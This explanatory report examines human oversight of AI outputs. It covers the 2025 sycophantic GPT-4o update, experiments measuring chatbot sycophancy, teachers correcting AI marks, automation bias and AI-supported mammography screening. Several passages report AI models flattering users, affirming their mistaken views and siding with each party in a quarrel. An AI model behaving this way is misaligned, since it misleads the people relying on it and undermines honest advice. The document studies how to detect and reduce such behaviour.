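Debate doesn't remove the need for separate checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large change to a program. One model says that a function works, and the other replies that it relies on a library whose version in the live product differs from the documented one. The human judge looks up the version number. If the debate were about a lung nodule missing from a hospital summary, the judge would open the scan report. In both cases the debate identifies the right check, but a person still has to do it. Debate could solve the problem of not knowing in advance which error an output contains, if the judge has access to the records and uses them.

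Liu's judges had no records to consult, only the two sides' accounts of the story. Those who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive. Better judges may simply pay more attention to evidence, but an experiment could easily test whether telling people to do so makes them more accurate.

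## The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the limits of user approval

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no second model to argue the other side. They read one answer, judge it themselves, and sometimes click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies use these ratings to evaluate and train new models. Users are therefore the main reviewers of a model's tendency to agree with them, and an April 2025 update to ChatGPT showed how badly this can work.

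### The April 2025 update

On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from that week, describes the withdrawn model's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

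OpenAI trains the model, much as it trained CriticGPT, to write responses that score highly, in this case on several *reward signals*. According to the longer account, the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that each change looked useful by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

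An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, although the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

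Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it either. OpenAI had to weigh the staff's vague concerns against the good test results, and it released the update because users had liked it.

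Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. That commitment is probably the most important change, because the testers had already noticed something and the company overruled them. But OpenAI published no figures on how often its testers raise false alarms. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models early, which won't help much if it only asks them whether they like the model.

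### Why users miss it

A doctor can check the dose in a hospital summary against the drug chart. A user who receives sycophantic agreement can often check it only against their own belief, which caused the error in the first place. The model is following the user, the reverse of the more familiar problem of professionals deferring to an AI's suggestion.

Ratings from people with a mistaken belief can be worse than useless. Suppose such users give a thumbs-down to 10% of the answers that wrongly agree with them and 40% of the answers that rightly correct them. As reviewers, they have a catch rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, which gives a d′ of about −1.0. The negative value means that they flag good answers more readily than bad ones. Collecting more of these ratings makes the average more precise without making it any less wrong, so a larger user trial might well have misled OpenAI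 in the same way. (Users also rate many answers that have nothing to do with their beliefs, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong.)

It also matters that a chatbot usually flatters one person in private. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people often flatter each other in meetings or at social gatherings, where bystanders can notice and even ridicule it.

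*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which other people did see the question. Someone couldn't find a bin in a park and left their rubbish hanging on a tree. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". On the Reddit forum where the story came from, a reader replied that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home. Developers train models on *preference datasets*, which record people's choices between answers, and the paper found that these datasets also reward sycophantic responses.

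### What people like about sycophantic models

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared how well a model sticks to correct answers with how much people like it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions and with three different personas. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement and kept its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The mildly sycophantic persona looked for reasons why the user might be right, and the strongly sycophantic one agreed even if that meant being less accurate.

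The researchers measured accuracy under pressure by asking the model about common misconceptions and having a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers. They also ran two studies with people. In one, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. In the other, 198 participants asked for feedback on two emails they had written. Each participant used only one persona.

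| | Objective | Unmodified | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy on other questions, without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Average improvement in emails (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

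People who discussed policy with the objective persona rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the unmodified model. Its respect rating averaged 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the unmodified model, perhaps because that model already agreed with users often.

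These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate conversations, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer. The accuracy test also favours the objective persona, because a model could do well on it by never changing its answer.

The personas made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. People lost confidence in their opinion more often with the objective persona (13.9% of discussions) than with the unmodified model (3.6%), but this result became less certain after correction for the number of outcomes tested. With about 50 people per persona and fairly easy emails, the studies could have missed small effects.

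The objective persona's tone may have put people off more than its disagreement did. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by giving sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI the same instructions on tone. Of 500 people who tried all three without labels, 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. This is a problem for another of OpenAI's remedies, letting users choose from several default personalities, because many would presumably choose the flattering one.

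People do dislike some parts of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three studies to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The resulting scale uses eight statements to measure three parts of sycophancy. The last two studies also measured how each part relates to trust, with 0 meaning no relationship.

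| Part of sycophancy | Example of a statement | Correlation with trust in the two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Excitement | "Was enthusiastic about the conversation" | 0.24 and 0.25 |

People's intention to use the chatbot followed the same pattern. A company that trained a model on approval would therefore have a reason to remove obvious flattery but not uncritical agreement, which is more likely to mislead people. These are correlations among outside readers, though, and people might like agreement more when a chatbot is agreeing with them.

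### Advice about a quarrel

The evidence that sycophancy changes people's intentions is stronger for personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a response that supported or criticised them.

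After talking to the flattering model about a real conflict, people rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Both differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 43–62% and 21–28% respectively. In letters to the other person, 50% of people apologised or admitted fault after a flattering response and 75% after a critical one.

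People still rated the flattering responses 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Some described it as "objective" and "fair", and Cheng and colleagues found that people mentioned objectivity about equally often with both models. Asking users whether an answer seemed unbiased would therefore not be a useful check.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared a sycophantic AI with a critical one, so some of the difference could come from the critical AI making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral responses as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an additional study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person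 more or consider that person's perspective less.

It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and apologising isn't always right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of how well users judge advice, because people rated advice higher when it contradicted the Reddit verdict.

### Asking again with the opposite view

A tester can check for sycophancy as in the museum pass example, by asking again without the opinion, and can also ask with the opposite one. In an invented example, someone has $5,000 in savings earning 4% a year and owes $5,000 on a credit card that charges 20%. Paying off the card would save about $1,000 in interest over a year and lose about $200, so it is the better choice if the person has other money for emergencies. A tester puts the question to four models 100 times in each of these versions:

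1. The user states no view.
2. The user says, "I think I should pay off the card. Am I right?"
3. The user says, "I think I should keep my savings. Am I right?"
4. The user states no view, but the card charges no interest for the next year.

The table shows how often each model recommends paying off the card now. The "swing" is the result for version 2 minus the result for version 3.

| Model | 1. No view | 2. Favours paying | 3. Favours saving | 4. No interest | Swing |
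|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | 97% | 94% | 10% | +3 |
| Sycophantic | 90% | 99% | 29% | 10% | +70 |
| Contrary | 90% | 45% | 95% | 12% | −50 |
| Stubborn | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 0 |

The steady and sycophantic models both agree with nearly everyone who wants to pay off the card. Only version 3 shows that the sycophantic model is following the user. The contrary model tends to reject whatever the user suggests. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the usual measures of sycophancy treat zero as the best score, so they can't show when a model has over-corrected like this.

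Repeating each version also helps separate sycophancy from ordinary inconsistency. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) lists the failure to separate the two as a weakness of the common test in which a user asks, "Are you sure about that?"

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested a small Llama model by giving it opposite opinions on 25 topics. The model was sycophantic about pets, usually agreeing that cats are better than dogs but also that dogs are better than cats. Its preference for books over movies was stable, since it agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies. The 90% agreement alone would have looked just as sycophantic. The model also generally agreed that the Earth is round and rarely that it is flat.

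A user's wording can also reveal what they want to hear. *SyPS* (2026) compares neutral questions with versions in which the user asks for reassurance that they are right.

A tester can present each side of a dispute to the model separately. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take "a much-needed night" out with her coworkers. The model told each of them that they were not in the wrong.

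Naveed and Fain ran 1,591 pairs like this. The objective persona supported both sides in 19.4% of them, the unmodified model in 24.6%, and the strongly sycophantic persona in 62.7%. Supporting both sides may sometimes be reasonable, because in some disputes neither side did much wrong and the models could only answer that the user was or wasn't at fault. The word "much-needed" also makes the mother's story more sympathetic. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for judging a single answer.

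A tester should also use the version of the model that the public uses. Klem and Peters found that DeepSeek supported both sides in 43% of pairs in its consumer app, compared with 82.3% through its developer interface. More often, though, the consumer app was more sycophantic.

For feedback on someone's work, the equivalent check is to hide who wrote it. Naveed and Fain asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a comment from the user. Excluding ties, the unmodified model's feedback was more positive in 79.5% of comparisons when the user said they had written the piece, and in 94.7% when the user said they really liked it, where 50% would mean no effect. Even with the objective persona, the figure was about 65% in both cases. Someone who wants candid feedback should therefore hide their opinion of the work as well as their authorship.

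### Reviewers with no stake in the answer

An outside reader can also recognise sycophancy without running the model again. The last two studies by Rehani and colleagues used chatbots that the researchers had instructed to either flatter or challenge users. In one study, readers' sycophancy scores for the average flattering chatbot were higher than those for about 99% of the challenging ones, if the scores follow a normal curve. AI judges separated the two kinds even more clearly.

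These chatbots were extreme cases, and ordinary models are probably harder to classify. The scale also counts agreement whether or not the user deserves it, so a chatbot that supports someone with a justified complaint will score higher than one that argues with them. An outside reviewer therefore needs not only independence but also evidence, such as the other person's account of a quarrel or the list of diagnoses for the patient whose doctor mentioned dementia.

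Telling a model that an independent reviewer will read its answer is no substitute for actual independent review. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, questions along with a user's wrong suggestion. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The suggestion influenced the answers about equally in both cases.

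The researchers think the models give the user's claim too much weight as evidence, and that seeking approval is a smaller part of the problem. The same wrong claim had a stronger effect when it seemed to come from an expert or a reference work. An AI judge that reads the whole conversation could make the same mistake, so it seems safer to have the judge answer the question before it sees the user's opinion.

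### When agreement is right

Users are often right, and they sometimes know things a model doesn't. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that politeness and cooperation can be useful even when they look like sycophancy. A company that only tried to reduce agreement could end up with the stubborn model from the credit card example, which has a swing of zero but still tells people to rush to pay off a card that charges no interest.

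Real models show signs of this problem. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much better on this measure, but when a supposedly reliable source made the same suggestion, it adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 missed many chances to correct itself.

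*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how a model responds to pushback and to evidence. If the model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" If that answer is wrong, the user supplies a note with relevant evidence. A good model keeps its answer in the first case and changes it in the second.

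When the researchers trained small open models to resist pressure, the models often became worse at using evidence. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 49–54 points less often. Training models to resist pressure and use evidence together reduced this conflict but didn't remove it. Similarly, when Buchan adjusted a model's internal activity to suppress sycophancy, the model also became less likely to agree with true statements. Tests of sycophancy therefore also need to measure how well a model responds to good evidence.

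Testing warmth requires a different comparison, in which the verdict stays the same and only the tone changes. In one of their experiments on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared a friendly and a machine-like version of each response. Tone had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A model can therefore tell someone kindly that they are wrong, and making it colder is unlikely to fix sycophancy. But Rehani and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic, so a developer who changes a model's tone should run the paired questions again.

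## Teachers correcting wrong marks from an AI

Chatbot users are poor judges of answers that agree with them, partly because they want to be right. A teacher checking someone else's marking ought to be a better reviewer, with professional training and no personal stake in the result. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

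Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. They also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one part was correct. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then asked what mark the work deserved.

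A wrong mark is a detail error. Teachers could easily find this one by counting the correct parts and doubling the number.

### How much of the error teachers corrected

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, in either direction:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 in both versions, while one who raised a harsh 5 to 7 had a gap of 1.

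| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. The paper reports that the remaining gap was 22% larger with the AI label. The raw averages differ by 0.20 marks, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, such as subject, county and experience, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.30 marks, which is 22% of the 1.39-mark gap for a colleague's harsh mark. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 marks.

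The figure doesn't mean that teachers missed 22% more errors. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers kept the 5 and half gave an 8, or that everyone gave 6.5. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), an account from Megalokonomou's university, states that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction". But average gaps can't show how many teachers corrected the mark, so the experiment doesn't provide a catch rate in the strict sense.

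For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

Teachers also corrected less of the lenient error than of the harsh one, whichever label they saw, perhaps because few teachers like to give 2 out of 10. Students have no reason to appeal against a lenient mark, so a school might rely partly on appeals to catch harsh marks and use second markers to look for lenient ones.

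Teachers corrected marks by different amounts depending on the direction of the error and its supposed source, even though the size of the error, the task and the kind of reviewer stayed the same. A school that wants to know how well its teachers would correct an AI's marks should test them with some marks that are too high and some that are too low, and should tell them that an AI gave the marks if they will know this in practice.

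### Why a harsh mark might seem competent

After marking, teachers rated the source of the 5 on its ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The researchers suggest that a harsh marker looks competent, so teachers leave its decision alone.

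The ratings don't fit this explanation well, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions. The difference was smaller for harsh marks, so perhaps a harsh mark hurt the AI's reputation less than it hurt a colleague's. Teachers who had just accepted a mark may also have rated its source more highly to justify their decision. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

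In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou called this contrast between teachers' opinions and behaviour the most surprising finding. A survey of how much reviewers trust an AI could therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it. The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. But the estimates for different groups overlap, so it would be premature to choose reviewers by age or qualifications.

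The online scenario also leaves out much of what happens in a school. No real student's mark was at stake, the survey took about seven minutes, and each teacher made only one decision about a wrong mark. Real marking systems may explain their marks, and teachers learn over time how reliable those systems are. Because every mark in the experiment was wrong, it can't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often teachers would change a correct mark.

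The checklist also made the error obvious, so the experiment probably measured teachers' willingness to overrule a mark more than their ability to notice a mistake. A simple program could have caught every error by adding up the correct parts. In ordinary marking, the harder job is deciding which parts are correct, and teachers may defer to an AI either more or less when that is unclear.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

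In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender", their term for the related habit of adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

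Participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. People with a chatbot were also more confident than those without, although about half of its answers were wrong.

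When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates its influence, because many people would have reached the planted answer alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It is also hard to tell from these results whether people stopped thinking, as the term "surrender" implies, or thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

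Another experiment tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (catch rate) | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice rejected (false-alarm rate) | 12.4% | 7.8% |
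| d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Questions answered correctly when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Questions answered correctly with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Reward and feedback made people better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice, and did much worse than equally motivated people with no chatbot. Shaw and Nave always combined reward and feedback, so they can't say which one helped. Feedback would also be hard to provide at work, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. An employer could plant some known errors and tell reviewers which ones they had missed.

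Time pressure barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with 30 seconds per question and 74.6% with unlimited time). But across the three experiments, people under time pressure rejected the wrong advice and found the right answer in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than others. A hurried reviewer may sense that something is wrong without having time to correct it, so it could help to let reviewers flag a doubtful answer without supplying the right one.

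### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is probably the easiest remedy. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people play doctors and judge whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue samples. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

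In the first experiment, some students learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, the warning said only that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified samples with the mix the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | AI on, no warning | AI on, warning | AI off, no warning | AI off, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
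| First (20% wrong) | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Second (general warning) | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| Third (general warning) | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

The warning seemed to work well in the second experiment, but the same wording had no significant effect in the third while the AI was on. Another group in that experiment never had the AI's help and misclassified only 4% of these samples in the first part. People could therefore do the task almost perfectly without the AI, and its suggestions caused them to make errors even after a warning.

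Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people in the third experiment once the AI was off, since the warned group no longer did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

They also recommend telling users an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Students who were told that 80% of the recommendations were correct misclassified 20% of the samples, which is between the other two groups in that experiment, but the difference between hearing "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant. Knowing how often an AI is wrong also doesn't show a reviewer which answers are wrong. The students who received no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, when the true rate was 17%) but still followed its wrong advice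 most often.

These experiments also give reason to be cautious about the teachers' results. Vicente and Matute compared an AI that wrongly reported disease with one that wrongly reported health, and found no reliable difference in how often people followed them. They suggest that people without medical training, judging an invented disease, may not have cared which mistake they made. The direction of an error may matter only when reviewers have strong views about which mistake is worse, and a hospital would need to test whether it matters to its own staff.

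In a study reported by DHInsights, doctors seemed no better at spotting an AI's classification errors than lay people in earlier research. But experts can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Warning those radiologists about AI errors could easily lead them to give the predictions even less weight.

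The third experiment suggests that an on-screen warning, which a company might add to meet the EU AI Act's requirement on automation bias, could do very little while people are using the system.

### Judging first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested stronger measures called "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. One such measure asks for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. The measures reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it, so users' preferences may again be a poor guide.

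Measures that force people to reflect mostly helped those who enjoy demanding thinking. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy it less were more likely to follow wrong answers, so they may need these measures more but benefit less from them.

Having people judge before they see the AI's answer should work best when they are good at the task without help. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people working alone were right about 96% of the samples that the AI got wrong, so their own answers would nearly always have disagreed with the AI's and exposed its error. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people working alone often made the same mistake as the chatbot. In those cases, a person's first answer would match the chatbot's, and the agreement might make both look more reliable.

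Teachers could mark the work before seeing the AI's mark, and software could send any difference of two or more marks to a second teacher. In the Greek experiment, any teacher who had used the checklist correctly would have differed from the AI by three marks. Marking first also prevents teachers from staying close to a mark they have already seen, which they did whether it came from a colleague or the AI. But it saves no time, because the teacher still does all the marking. A school could do it for a random sample of work to find out how often the AI is wrong and in which direction.

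### Highlighting possible errors and omissions

Someone can think hard about an AI's answer and still not know where to look for errors. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture that tried to help by highlighting parts of the text. In it, 140 Accenture researchers used ChatGPT's output to write two executive summaries. One group saw highlights for correct content, possible errors and possible omissions, another saw them only for possible errors and omissions, and a third saw none.

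Full highlighting helped people detect errors and omissions but also slowed them down. Highlighting only the possible problems seemed the best compromise. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives no catch rates, so readers can't tell how large the benefit was. All three groups answered similarly when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, so the highlights may not have taught them much they could use without the tool.

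The highlighting tool was hypothetical. A real one would have to find the problems itself, and AI judges missed most omissions from clinical notes even with the best methods. Readers might then pay less attention to text with no highlights, much as users of the web-browsing agent trusted its green ticks.

Still, highlighting can help people catch omissions in a way that warnings and rewards can't. The Greek teachers had a checklist in front of them, so extra care might have been enough to correct the mark. Extra care won't reveal a lung nodule that a summary leaves out, but a highlight could prompt the doctor to look for it. Measures that make people more careful therefore can't replace a check that suits the error.

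### When a required reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems, because people who can't reliably correct an algorithm still make it seem safer than it is. Vicente and Matute cite Green when they warn that unfounded faith in human reviewers can make developers, companies and government agencies less accountable for the harm their systems cause.

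Suppose a school requires teachers to approve every mark given by software that often marks too harshly. When a student complains, the school can say that a teacher approved the mark, and the software company can say that its product only makes suggestions. The teacher gets the blame for failing to correct an error that teachers tend to correct only partly. Without the approval rule, parents might have asked sooner whether the school should use the software at all.

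One reply is that people can test oversight and redesign it. Megalokonomou told Dolan that meaningful oversight needs "structured checks and clear accountability mechanisms", and that people tend to assume it works instead of testing it. Monash Business School quotes Megalokonomou as saying that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, which fits the weak effect of warnings in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. The Greek team is developing training that shows teachers when their own judgment is likely to go wrong, but this training still needs to be tested.

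The experiments support this reply up to a point. Reward and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, so poor oversight isn't inevitable. But no remedy came close to eliminating the problem, and a remedy that works in one experiment can fail in another. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision, so an organisation can comply without measuring how many errors its reviewers correct.

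Testing answers Green's objection only if a bad result has consequences. A school that found its teachers couldn't correct the software's harsh marks would have to change the process or stop using the software. Another option is to stop asking people to review the AI's answers. In a 2023 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

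## Deciding which mammograms need a second reader

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). A 2023 paper by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cites an estimate that this *double reading* finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading. That is more than 2,000 extra readings for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. An escalation rule could reserve the second reader for the scans most likely to need one.

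In double reading, the second radiologist doesn't always work independently of the first. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each scan independently. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion. Both countries settle difficult cases in joint meetings.

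### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial tested such a rule in Skåne. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and nearly all the others went to one. (Transpara recognises patterns in images and is not a language model, but any model that decides how closely people look at its output raises the same problem.)

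Radiologists could see the score and, for scans that scored 8 or more, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. They made every decision about whether to call a woman back for more tests. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported how many cancers the radiologists found in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

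| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

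An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The catch rate is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 338 out of 420.

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers radiologists missed. Some of these cancers grow after the scan or never show up on it. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The number also leaves out slow-growing cancers that radiologists overlook and then find in the next round.

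ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support reduced cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. That is too strong, because the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. AI support therefore saved 44% of the readings without a large rise in interval cancers, and perhaps with a small fall.

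The higher catch rate may also overstate the benefit to the women screened. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms, and finding them raises the catch rate whether or not it helps the women. Still, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, than the other group.

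The trial can't show which part of the new procedure produced the gain. Removing second readers should, if anything, lower the number of cancers found, so the AI's scores and marks probably more than made up for any loss. A trial that gave two radiologists the AI's help on every scan might have found even more cancers, but it wouldn't have saved any readings.

### When a cancer gets a low score

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by risk score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

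| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 scans | Radiologists | Marks available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | One | No |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | One | Yes |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | Two | Yes |

The scores were informative, since 85% of the cancers were among the 7% of scans that scored 10. But if a scan with cancer scores 3, it gets no second reader and no marks, and its only reader has already seen the AI's low-risk score.

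Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and fewer missed cancers on high-scoring ones. A low score raises the radiologist's threshold for flagging a scan. This is sensible when the score is right, but a wrongly low score makes the radiologist less likely to correct the AI's error.

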